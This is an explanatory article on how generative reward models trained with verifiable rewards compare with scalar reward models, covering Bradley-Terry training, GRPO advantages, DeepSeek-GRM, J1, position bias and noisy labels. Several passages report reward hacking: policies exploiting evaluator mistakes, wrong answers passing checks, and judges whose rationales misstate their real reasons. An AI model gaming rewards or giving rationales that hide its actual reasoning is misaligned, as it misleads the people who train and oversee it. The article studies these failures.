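# Generative reward models trained with verifiable rewards, compared with scalar reward models

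## What reward models do and how the two kinds are built

A reward model rates a language model's output so that a training procedure can make highly rated output more likely. Developers need one mostly for tasks where a program can't check the answer, as it can for arithmetic or for code that comes with tests. Such tasks include judging whether a letter of condolence has the right tone, or which of two contract summaries would serve a reader better. People can make these judgments, but far too slowly for a training run that produces hundreds of thousands of new responses. The reward model therefore learns from a limited set of human judgments and then rates the new responses in people's place.

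A scalar reward model returns a single number for a response. A generative reward model writes an explanation, called the rationale, and then a verdict. Developers can train the generative kind with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its verdict matches a known label.

Both designs fit into reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, divide into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good responses. They then sample two responses per prompt from that model, ask people which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. Each record, consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one, is a preference pair. In the last stage a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now the "policy", to maximise

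$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the policy's response and *r* the reward model's score. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has drifted from its starting model, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that a policy in training moves steadily away from the text the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate. The penalty is there to limit this.

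Human labels are expensive, so a common variant called reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses a language model to do the labelling. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two uses of reward models outside the training loop: picking the best of N candidate answers when a user asks a question (best-of-N), and filtering model-written text to build new training data.

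### Building a scalar reward model

Developers build a reward model from an ordinary language model, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each position. The language model's output layer turns the latest hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a scalar reward model, developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual arrangement, in which the new layer reads the hidden state at the last token of the combined prompt and response.

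Nobody can supply the right number to train towards. An annotator can tell that one response beats another, but not that it deserves exactly 2.0. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, gets round this. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. With each strength written as the exponential of a score, the probability that the chosen response *c* beats the rejected response *r* becomes

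$$P(c \succ r)=\frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c}+e^{s_r}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_c-s_r)}}$$

where *s* stands for the score. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability: $L=-\ln P(c \succ r)$.

Suppose the model scores the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1, so the probability *P* is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference is *P* − 1, which is −0.27 in the first case and −0.73 in the second. Training therefore raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one more strongly when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

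The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, and a model could add any constant to all its scores for a given prompt without changing its loss. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing scores across prompts is risky. Mahan and colleagues note that this arbitrary offset can make reinforcement learning unstable, and that earlier RLHF work dealt with it by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt.

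The label also discards information, since most datasets keep only which response won, not by how much. For its Llama 2 language model, Meta included the size of the preference in the loss as a margin. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing improvements.

A scalar reward model is quick to run because it reads the text once and outputs a number, but it gives no reason for that number. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* that a score alone gives a human reviewer nothing to inspect, and that the model readily learns accidental patterns in its training data. If the preferred responses in a dataset happen to be longer, for example, the model will probably learn to give longer responses higher scores.

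### Building a generative reward model

A generative reward model keeps the output layer and writes its judgement as text. Its input is a single prompt containing the grading instructions, the user's request and, in the most common format, two responses marked A and B. The template that Lambert reproduces comes from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. Under this template, the model is instructed to write a short comparison first, to avoid favouring a response for its position or length, and to end with the letter A, B or C (for a tie) inside double square brackets. A few lines of ordinary code then extract the letter from the output.

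In an example from Mahan and colleagues, a user asked for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A was "Dolphin and shark." Response B offered sharks, whales and dolphins. An untrained language model acting as judge compared the responses on helpfulness, depth and level of detail, found B more informative and chose it. After training, the same model also wrote that A lacked detail, but it then wrote that the user had asked for two species and B had named three, and it chose A. A scalar model would have returned only two numbers, so a reviewer could not have told whether the request for exactly two species had affected the scores.

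A language model computes each token from the tokens before it, so the verdict can depend on the rationale only if the rationale comes first.

Parsing can fail, so designers have to decide how to score a failure. Ye and colleagues had their judge write a structured record with one field for the rationale and one for the better answer, and they treated any output without a clear preference as a wrong judgment.

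### The first trained judges

At first, people prompted a capable language model to judge responses without training it to judge. In 2024, three papers trained the judge instead and compared it with a scalar model built from the same labels.

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) worked mainly on mathematics, where the label records whether a solution reaches the correct answer. Their model is given one problem and one solution and asked whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability it gives to the token "Yes". In the fuller version, the model first writes a step-by-step check, and the score is the average of that probability over 32 separately sampled checks. For training text, they had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write checks with access to a reference solution, and discarded the checks that reached the wrong verdict.

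In one test problem, Tim cancels a 60-dollar cable package. He replaces it with Netflix for 10 dollars, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each but are 20% off as a pair. The solution being scored overlooks the word "each", so it prices the pair at 8 dollars instead of 16 and reports a saving of 42 dollars instead of 34. The scalar verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier recalculated the price of the pair, found the error and gave the solution 0.0015.

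The paper's headline result is a rise in accuracy from 37.9% to 53.5% on a set of abstract algebra questions, but the lower figure is for the answer-writing model without a verifier. A scalar verifier choosing among the same 32 candidate solutions reached 50%, 3.5 points below the generative verifier. A generative version that answered "Yes" or "No" without writing a check did about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better. So most of the generative verifier's gain over the scalar one came from the written check, and little came from getting the score from a token.

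Mahan and colleagues applied the idea to general preferences, using Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The model wrote several judgments of each preference pair, and they used the stored label to mark each judgment right or wrong. They then trained the model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on pairs of one right and one wrong judgment. DPO raises the probability of one text relative to another without a separate reward model. A variant trained only to imitate the right judgments did no better than the untrained judge, scoring 67.4% on held-out pairs against 67.75%.

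The DPO judge outperformed the Bradley-Terry model on unfamiliar data. After training on general instructions, it scored 81.9% on RewardBench, a benchmark drawn from other sources. A version that gave verdicts without rationales scored 78.9%, which was still higher than the Bradley-Terry model's score. After training on mathematics, code and logic problems, the DPO judge scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, while the Bradley-Terry model scored below chance.

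Ye and colleagues' judge, Con-J (for contrastive judgments), also learned by DPO from its own right and wrong judgments. When all eight judgments sampled for a pair of responses favoured the same one, the researchers created a contrast by telling the model which response was better, once truthfully and once falsely, and having it argue for each. On text-creation tasks, training on the right judgments alone gave 54.6% accuracy, a point above the untrained model, while training on both right and wrong judgments gave 72.4%.

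| Work | Test | Scalar model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | College mathematics, best of 32 | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Abstract algebra, best of 32 | 50.0% | 53.5% |
| Mahan and colleagues | General instructions, held-out pairs | about 73–74% | 73.9% |
| Mahan and colleagues | Mathematics, code and logic, held-out pairs | about 94% | 90.2% |
| Ye and colleagues | Text creation | 69.4% | 72.4% |
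| Ye and colleagues | Mathematics | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Ye and colleagues | Code | 69.4% | 70.1% |

None of these gaps is much above four points, and one of them favours the scalar model. Of the three Con-J results, only the one for text creation was statistically significant. The generative figures from Zhang and from Mahan also use 32 sampled judgments each, while the scalar model uses a single pass. The early evidence therefore suggests that, on familiar data, generative models perform about as well as scalar models but need more computation. The case for the generative design depends more on its performance on unfamiliar data and on the rationales it produces.

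Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade Con-J's rationales at five stages of training. As training went on, the rationales became more correct but matched the verdicts less well. In one example, soldiers have to build 2,000 metres of line and average 350 metres a day for the first three days, and the question is how many metres a day they must build over the last two. One answer is 700 metres and the other is 475, which is correct. Con-J picked 475, but in its rationale it described both answers as accurate and focused on how the calculations were written out. The researchers suspect this mismatch occurs because the labels supervise only the verdict.

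A second experiment found a clearer benefit from the rationales, which made Con-J more resistant to bias. The researchers planted a bias in the training data, for instance by padding the better answers, and then tested on pairs with the bias reversed. Con-J did better than the scalar model. It also did better than a copy of itself that gave verdicts without rationales, once more than a fifth of the data had a formatting bias or more than a third had a length bias. On ordinary test pairs, the copy did just as well as Con-J.

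### What "verifiable" means for a judge

The judges in all three papers were trained on stored text. In the newer approach, the judge writes new judgments throughout training, and a rule determines the reward for each one. This approach borrows from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open recipe for training language models. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the learned reward *r* with a checking function that returns a fixed value for a correct answer (10 in Tulu 3) and zero otherwise. For school mathematics, the function extracts the last number from the response and compares it with the stored answer.

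RLVR raised an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%, and adding a learned reward model's scores to the rule's only made the results noisier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says RLVR's key advantage is that it has no reward-model error, though it notes that a policy may still find wrong answers that pass the check. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) credits the method with removing the subjectivity of human preferences. RLVR applies to a narrower range of tasks than RLHF. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) notes that most RLVR work has stayed with mathematics, code and logic puzzles, where well-structured reference answers exist.

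Training a model to judge responses seems to make verifiable rewards usable on open-ended tasks. For example, there is no reference answer for which of two condolence letters is better, but if the pair has a preference label, a program can check whether the judge's choice matches it. The judge receives a reward of +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Several later judges were trained this way, including RM-R1, which writes its own grading criteria before it judges.

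"Verifiable" means something different in judging than in arithmetic, where the rule compares an answer with a fact. When a model judges responses, the rule compares its opinion with an earlier one from a person or a machine. For Con-J's in-house data, one annotator labelled each pair and a second checked the label. UltraFeedback, the dataset behind Mahan's results on general instructions, consists of AI feedback. The claims about error-free and objective rewards hold for the comparison of two letters but not for the label, and any mistake or prejudice in the label carries over into the reward. Labels for the correctness of mathematical solutions, like those in Zhang's work, are an exception because they record facts.

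Reward models are also more likely to be right by chance, since random guessing seldom gives the answer to a word problem but picks the better of two responses half the time. Rewarding only the verdict therefore treats a lucky guess the same as a sound argument. When Zhang and colleagues built their training data, they found that many checks ending in the correct "Yes" or "No" were still poor, so they gave the model writing the checks a reference solution.

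### How GRPO turns rewards into training

A reward of +1 or −1 does not yet determine how much to change the model. Many judge-training projects settle that with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper relative of the standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforces outputs that beat the prediction. GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of outputs for the same input and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of output *i*, meaning the strength and direction of the push it receives, is

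$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

While a judge is in training, it is the policy in these formulas, and its outputs are judgments. Suppose it writes eight judgments of one preference pair. Six verdicts match the label and get a reward of +1, and two do not and get −1. The mean reward is (6 − 2)/8, or 0.5, so the matching judgments lie 0.5 above the mean and the others 1.5 below it. The average squared deviation is (6 × 0.25 + 2 × 2.25)/8 = 0.75, so the standard deviation is 0.87. Each matching judgment therefore has an advantage of 0.5/0.87, or 0.58, and each mismatch has −1.5/0.87, or −1.73. The eight advantages sum to zero. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages as +1 and −1, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

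These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Software that divides by one less than the group size gives 0.54 and −1.62.

The algorithm then raises or lowers the probability of every token in a judgment according to that judgment's advantage, and clips the change to limit how far a single update moves the model. Because every token shares the same advantage, the whole rationale becomes more likely if the final letter is right and less likely if it is wrong, regardless of how careful the reasoning was.

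If all eight verdicts match the label, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) mentions this constant as a stabiliser. The advantages are then all zero, and the group has no effect on the judge apart from any drift penalty. Pairs that are so easy or so hard that all eight verdicts agree therefore use computing time without improving the judge, and the share of easy pairs grows as the judge gets better.

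In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages when nearly all outputs in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. If one judgment in eight matches the label, its advantage is 2.65, against −0.38 for each of the other seven. This usefully reinforces a rare success when the pair is hard and the label is correct, but when the label is wrong, it gives the largest advantage to the one judgment that repeated the mistake.

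GRPO and RLVR are often used together, but neither requires the other. Tulu 3 combined verifiable rewards with PPO, and DeepSeekMath first ran GRPO with rewards from a learned reward model.

### What the comparison turns on

General accounts disagree about which design is more accurate. Lambert writes that generative models tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Liu and colleagues conclude that in some reasoning settings generative models typically beat scalar ones built on the same base model, though they usually take longer per judgment. Which is more accurate depends partly on the test, the size of the models and the number of judgments behind each score.

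A generative reward model uses hundreds of tokens to explain its verdict, while a scalar model uses none. The explanation could justify the extra computation by making the verdict more accurate, making the judge harder to mislead, or giving a reviewer something to check. The last benefit requires the explanation to contain the real reasons for the verdict, and the soldiers' problem shows that it may not.

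The third question is what happens when a policy is optimised against the reward model. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is measured without this optimisation. In training, the policy learns to produce whatever earns reward, including outputs that exploit the evaluator's mistakes. Pan and colleagues treat such reward hacking as a pervasive failure of the whole method. A scalar model and a judge that agree with the labels equally often may make quite different mistakes. Mahan and colleagues raised the question of optimising against generative models in 2024 and left it to later work.

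## Choosing the judging format and the reward that can be checked

A judge's format determines which labels it can learn from and how a developer can use it. A pairwise judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A pointwise judge scores each response separately. In a mixed format, the judge reads several responses together and scores each one.

### Pairs, single responses or several at once

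Judging is easier when the model sees both responses. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 70-billion-parameter pairwise and pointwise judges on the same preference pairs, then tested them on pairs with only one correct answer. The pairwise judge picked the correct answer 72.9% of the time, and the pointwise judge gave it the higher score 65.0% of the time. The pointwise figure is a slightly strict measure because ties count as errors, and that judge gave both answers the same score in 13.7% of cases. The researchers attribute these ties to the lack of a second response to compare with.

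Pairwise judging has practical drawbacks. A pairwise judge can't rate a single response, and comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 judgments, while a pointwise judge needs eight. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mostly used pointwise judges because pairwise ones made policy training much slower. A pairwise verdict may also depend on the order of the two responses.

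A judge that must answer A or B also can't mark two responses as equally good. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes a model built at the online retailer Shopee, adds a third verdict, "TIE". Shopee's judge compares the policy's output with a reference answer, and the policy gets a reward if its output is at least as good. Without the third verdict, the judge would have to pick a winner more or less at random when the two were equally good.

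The best-known judge in the mixed format is DeepSeek-GRM, from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls it pointwise because it returns a score for each response. But unlike J1's pointwise judge, which sees only one response at a time, DeepSeek-GRM reads all the responses together, so their order can affect the scores.

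| Format | Label needed | A random guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses, verdict A or B | Which is better | 1 time in 2 |
| Two responses, verdict A, B or tie | Which is better, or equal | 1 time in 3 |
| *n* responses, scored together | Which is best | At most 1 time in *n* |
| One response, scored 0 to 9 | A score | 1 time in 10, with credit for near misses |

### Rules for pairs and for scores

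For a pair with label *l* and a judge's verdict *l̂*, the usual reward is

$$r(l,\hat l)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat l=l\\ 0 \text{ or } -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The reward for a wrong verdict is 0 in *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and −1 in *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026). With GRPO the choice shouldn't matter, because both give the same advantages. But Whitehouse and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 60.4 over five benchmarks with a negative reward for wrong verdicts and 61.8 without it. A gap that small may be variation between training runs, or it may come from how the code treated outputs with no readable verdict.

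Scores need a different rule, because a judge that answers 6 when the label is 7 has done better than one that answers 0. Liu, Yu and colleagues used whole-number scores from 0 to 9. The largest possible error is 9, whose square is 81, and the reward for predicting *ŝ* when the true score is *s* is

$$r(s,\hat s)=1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81}$$

If the true score is 7, a prediction of 5 is off by 2 and earns 1 − 4/81, or 0.95. A prediction of 0 is off by 7 and earns 1 − 49/81, or 0.40. A judge that picked its scores at random would average 0.82 on that response, so a high average reward during training is weak evidence that the judge is good.

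GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group, which removes the generosity but lets a single wild error obscure the difference between an exact score and a near miss. Suppose the correct score is 7 and eight judgments of the same response give 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 0. The 0 accounts for most of the spread. Its advantage is −2.64, while the exact scores get 0.41 and the near misses 0.35. Training therefore strongly discourages the 0 and barely distinguishes a 7 from a 6. Once the group contains only 6s and 7s, the same small difference in reward produces a clear push towards 7.

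Human scores are harder to collect than preferences, and J1's pointwise judge is trained without them. During training, it scores the two responses in a preference pair separately, from 0 to 10 with decimals allowed. Both judgments earn a reward of 1 if the response labeled better received the higher score. This trains the judge to rank responses correctly, but the labels don't determine what level of quality a score of 8 represents.

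### What a format penalty adds

A format penalty gives an unreadable output a lower reward than a wrong verdict. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' pairwise rule, a verdict that matches the label receives 1, a mismatch 0 and an unreadable output −1. Suppose a judge produces eight outputs, with five matches, two mismatches and one that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 0.71 for a match, −0.71 for a mismatch and −2.12 for the unreadable output. Without the penalty, the unreadable output would receive 0, and its advantage would be −1.29, the same as for a mismatch.

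On hard pairs, the penalty for unreadable output can cause training to reinforce wrong verdicts. If seven verdicts are wrong and the eighth output is unreadable, the mean reward is −0.125. The reward for a wrong verdict is 0, which is above that mean, so each wrong verdict gets a positive advantage of 0.38 merely for being readable.

The value of a format penalty seems to depend on how often the starting model breaks the format. Liu, Yu and colleagues first trained their judges to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, and 5–10% of their outputs were malformed. Reinforcement learning brought this below 1%, and most of the improvement from that stage came from better formatting. Whitehouse and colleagues tried a reward for using the right tags around the reasoning and saw no benefit. DeepSeek-GRM was trained without format rewards, using a stronger penalty for drifting away from the starting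 model instead.

### DeepSeek-GRM

DeepSeek-GRM has 27 billion parameters and is built on Google's open model Gemma 2. It first writes principles, which are criteria suited to the particular request. It then critiques each response against those principles and gives the response a whole-number score from 1 to 10. DeepSeek calls the training method Self-Principled Critique Tuning.

The idea came from a small experiment on the "Chat Hard" part of RewardBench. Gemma 2 judged 59.1% of the pairs correctly without principles and 64.0% with principles it had written itself. It reached 68.0% with principles written by GPT-4o and kept only if they had led GPT-4o to the right judgment. Because this filtering used the correct answers, the 68.0% shows how much good principles can help, but not that a judge can find them on its own.

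Training has two stages. In the first, a larger DeepSeek model wrote three judgments for each item. The researchers threw out the wrong judgments, along with any item the model judged correctly all three times, because it was too easy. They also had the model write one judgment with the best response marked in the prompt. These hinted judgments sometimes skipped the analysis and just gave the known answer, especially on reasoning tasks. Gemma 2 then learned to imitate the remaining 186,000 judgments, mixed with 1.07 million general instruction examples.

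The second stage is GRPO on 237,000 items, with four judgments per item. If *j* is the response labelled best and *S* stands for the judge's scores, the reward for an item with two or more responses is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S_j>S_i \text{ for every other response } i\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A tie for first place therefore earns −1. The order of the remaining responses has no effect, so a judge that puts the best of four responses first and misorders the other three still earns the full reward. For single responses, the researchers used only questions with checkable answers. They labelled each response 1 if correct and 0 if not, and the judge's score had to equal the label.

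With a weak drift penalty, the judge's accuracy collapsed on parts of some benchmarks, such as ordinary chat. The researchers tried four penalty strengths and kept the highest.

| Version of the 27-billion-parameter judge | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| General instruction data only | 66.1 |
| General instruction data, then reinforcement learning | 68.7 |
| First stage only | 68.8 |
| Both stages | 69.9 |
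| Both stages, without principles | 67.5 |
| Both stages, 32 judgments added up | 71.0 |
| Both stages, 32 judgments filtered by the meta reward model | 72.8 |

Reinforcement learning added 2.6 points to a model that had not been trained to judge, but only 1.1 points to one that had completed the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate filtered judgments. Imitating these judgments could also provide most of the gain from rule-based rewards. The principles added 2.4 points.

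The last two rows of the table come from repeated sampling. The judge writes 32 judgments of the same responses, each with its own principles, and a program adds up the scores. Each response then has a total between 32 and 320 instead of a score between 1 and 10, which makes ties rarer and allows finer distinctions. Adding the meta reward model improves the results further. It predicts whether each judgment is correct, and the program discards the half rated less likely to be correct before adding up the rest. The best version of this generative judge therefore relies on a scalar reward model, because the meta reward model is scalar.

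The paper reports a gain of 3.1 points from using 32 judgments, or 4.9 with the meta reward model, over a single randomly sampled judgment, which scores 67.9. But a developer who wanted only one judgment would normally have the model choose its most probable token at each step, which scores 69.9. Measured from that score, the gains are 1.1 and 2.9 points.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also argue that extra sampling can substitute for a larger model. On RewardBench, their 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5 with 32 votes, about the same as a 671-billion-parameter version with one judgment (88.4). However, the larger version had trained on only 50,000 filtered judgments, without reinforcement learning, so the comparison is probably biased in favor of the smaller one.

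DeepSeek-GRM is weakest where answers are either right or wrong. The Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark has one part based on people's votes between chatbots and another based on questions with checkable answers. On the checkable part, DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8%, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on compatible data from the same collection scored 66.7%. DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy rose to 91.6% when it was given a reference answer. Evidently it could compare a response with a correct answer but often couldn't work out that answer itself.

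### J1

J1, from Meta's research lab FAIR, needs far less judging data. Its 22,000 preference pairs are all synthetic. About 5,000 start from problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. In each of these, the rejected response is a solution with the wrong final answer. The other 17,000 start from WildChat, a log of real ChatGPT conversations, where most requests have no single right answer.

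To make a pair from such a request, a language model writes an altered version of it and then a good answer to the altered version, which becomes the rejected response to the original request. In one example, the original puzzle places a table, a bag and a box in a line and asks whether the description is possible. It isn't, because the statements contradict one another. The altered puzzle changes the positions so that an arrangement exists. A careful answer to it correctly concludes "possible", which is wrong for the original puzzle.

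The method labels every pair without human annotation, whether the prompt is a mathematics problem or a request for creative writing. GRPO then trains the judge on its own written judgments, five per prompt. The judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and a further consistency rule gives a reward only when the verdict is correct in both orders of the pair. Whitehouse and colleagues compared versions that asked for a verdict, two scores, or both, and the results were within about two points of one another. They also trained a "multitask" judge on pairwise and pointwise judging together.

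| Judge | Five-benchmark average, before and after training | PPE questions with checkable answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 48.3 → 61.9 | 54.7 → 59.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 64.3 → 75.0 | 65.7 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, multitask | 77.3 → 80.8 | 66.5 → 76.8 |

Comparing J1 with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, gives an estimate of what reinforcement learning contributed. EvalPlanner used the same base models and the same kind of data but learned through two rounds of DPO. It averaged 56.2 at 8 billion parameters and 73.2 at 70 billion, so the estimated gain from J1's online training is 5.7 points at the smaller size and 1.8 at the larger.

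The comparison with DeepSeek-GRM is weaker evidence about the effect of training. J1's best judge scores 17 points higher than DeepSeek-GRM on the checkable part of PPE and was trained on less than a tenth as much preference data. But its base model, Qwen3-32B, already scored 66.5% before any training as a judge, above the trained DeepSeek-GRM's 59.8%.

J1's results also suggest a limit to synthetic pairs. The 70-billion-parameter judge gained 7.2 points on checkable questions but only 3.8 on PPE overall. Since people's votes make up roughly half of the benchmark, its agreement with those votes must have barely changed. The 32-billion-parameter judge shows the same pattern, with gains of 10.3 and 5.1. Training on rejected responses that answer a different request may teach a judge to spot errors and irrelevance, but not much about which of two sound answers people prefer.

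### Position bias and how training counters it

A judge with position bias favours a response because it comes first or second. Ordinary accuracy can hide this bias. If the better response is equally likely to come first or second, a judge that always picks the first one scores 50%, the same as a judge that flips a coin. Testing each pair in both orders exposes the bias. The always-first judge switches responses on every pair and is never right in both orders, while the coin-flipper switches on half of them and is right in both orders on a quarter.

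J1's 8-billion-parameter judge gave these results on PPE's checkable questions:

| Training | Right in one order | Right in both orders | Choice changes with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Each pair in one random order | 58.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Each pair in both orders | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, with the consistency reward | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

The untrained model did little better than a coin flip. Training on each pair in both orders, a standard remedy, hardly improved on using one random order on PPE, but it did help on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, where the share judged correctly in both orders rose from 36.6% to 42.0%. The consistency reward made a larger difference on PPE. A judge that always picks the first response earns the reward half the time under the plain rule but never under the consistency rule. A judge that guesses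 independently in each order earns the consistency reward only one time in four.

The consistency reward lowered accuracy in the original order by 0.8 points. The main results that Whitehouse and colleagues report for the 8-billion-parameter judge match the run without this reward, so those scores may not come with the lower rate of changed verdicts. Even with the reward and an instruction in J1's prompt to ignore the order, more than a quarter of verdicts depended on it.

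Scoring each response separately, or pointwise, removes the effect of response order but allows ties again. The 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge was right in both orders on 61.2% of pairs, below the pointwise judge's 65.0%, although the pairwise judge was more accurate on the ordinary measure, which doesn't require being right in both orders. Training on both formats improved results on each. The 32-billion-parameter multitask judge reached 70.6% with pointwise scoring, compared with 69.3% for a judge trained only on that format.

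Repeated sampling narrows the gap between pointwise and pairwise judges further. Averaging 32 scores per response raised the 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge's accuracy from 65.0% to 74.8%. Much of this gain probably came from breaking ties. Ties made up 13.7% of pairs, and getting half of them right would alone have added almost seven points. A majority vote over 32 pairwise verdicts raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, to 73.7%. A builder who can run many judgments per response therefore gives up little accuracy by choosing the pointwise format.

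Shuffling is the simplest remedy for position bias in judges that read several responses together. DeepSeek-GRM shuffles the responses before each repeated judgment, so that an advantage for one position tends to cancel out in the total score.

### What wrong labels do to the reward

The checking program treats every label as true. Suppose that a judge picks the truly better response with probability *a*, and that a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random. A verdict matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so with rewards of 1 and 0 the expected reward is

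$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e=e+(1-2e)\,a$$

The factor 1 − 2*e* is the share of a judge's accuracy gain that shows up in its average reward. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a ten-point gain in accuracy raises the average reward by only eight points. If 30% are wrong, it raises the reward by four. Random errors therefore slow learning, but the most accurate judge still gets the highest average reward as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

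Annotator errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. If annotators tended to choose the longer response regardless of quality, a judge with the same habit would get more reward than an accurate one, and more data from the same annotators wouldn't correct it. When annotators give scores, disagreement among them can also lead the judge to predict a score that nobody gave. If half of them give a response 3 and the other half 9, the squared-error reward is highest on average for predicting 6.

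Removing easy items, a common way of cleaning data, can raise the share of wrong labels. DeepSeek-GRM's training data excluded items that a smaller model had judged correctly three times out of three, since easy items teach little. A capable model usually disagrees with a wrong label, so mislabelled items look hard and stay in. If 50 of 1,000 pairs have the wrong label and the filter removes 400 correctly labelled pairs, the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 8.3%. GRPO then gives the mislabelled pairs extra weight, because it assigns large advantages to judgments that match the label when few do.

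Few people have measured how much this harms a finished judge, so most builders try to start with better labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues relabelled part of UltraFeedback to improve its quality. For subjective tasks, Sun and colleagues used HelpSteer3, whose labels come from several annotators who agreed with one another. For factual questions, they paired an answer that a program had found correct with one it had found wrong. J1's altered requests also avoid human disagreement, but nobody checks that the rejected response is worse.

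### Why a two-way verdict is a weak check

Even a perfect label checks very little of what a judge writes, because a judge that guesses between two responses will match the label half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, attribute this to pairwise comparisons having only two possible answers, whereas most mathematics problems have many.

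Suppose, for example, that a judge reasons soundly in 40 of 100 judgments, reaching the right verdict each time, and guesses in the other 60. About 30 of the guesses will be right, so the program will reward about 70 judgments, of which about 43% contain no sound reasoning. On mathematics problems where a guess has a 1% chance of being right, fewer than one of the 60 guesses would earn a reward on average.

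In one of the paper's examples, a judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It wrote that both were factually correct and chose A for its better structure. A human reviewer also chose A, but because B contained historical errors. The judge earned its full reward for the correct verdict, so training also made its false statement about B more likely. Wang and colleagues found that a substantial share of correct verdicts came with similarly flawed critiques, even when the judge was a strong model.

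Developers who train models on mathematics often drop true-or-false and multiple-choice questions for this reason, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. Nobody can rewrite a preference pair that way, so researchers have instead tried to check more of the output. Wang and colleagues compare the judge's critique with one written by a person. An unreadable output earns −1 and a wrong verdict 0, while a correct verdict earns

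$$1+\lambda R_{\text{process}}$$

Here $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the critique's main points overlap enough with those of the human critique and 0 if they don't, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the critique counts. In tests on two base models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, training with this reward produced more accurate verdicts than rewarding the verdict alone, and the lead was steady after about 70 training steps. Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers also trained a second model to predict the reward on pairs that have only a label. *EnGRICH* (2026) likewise starts from a small set of human critiques and tries to extend the evaluation points in them to the rest of the data.

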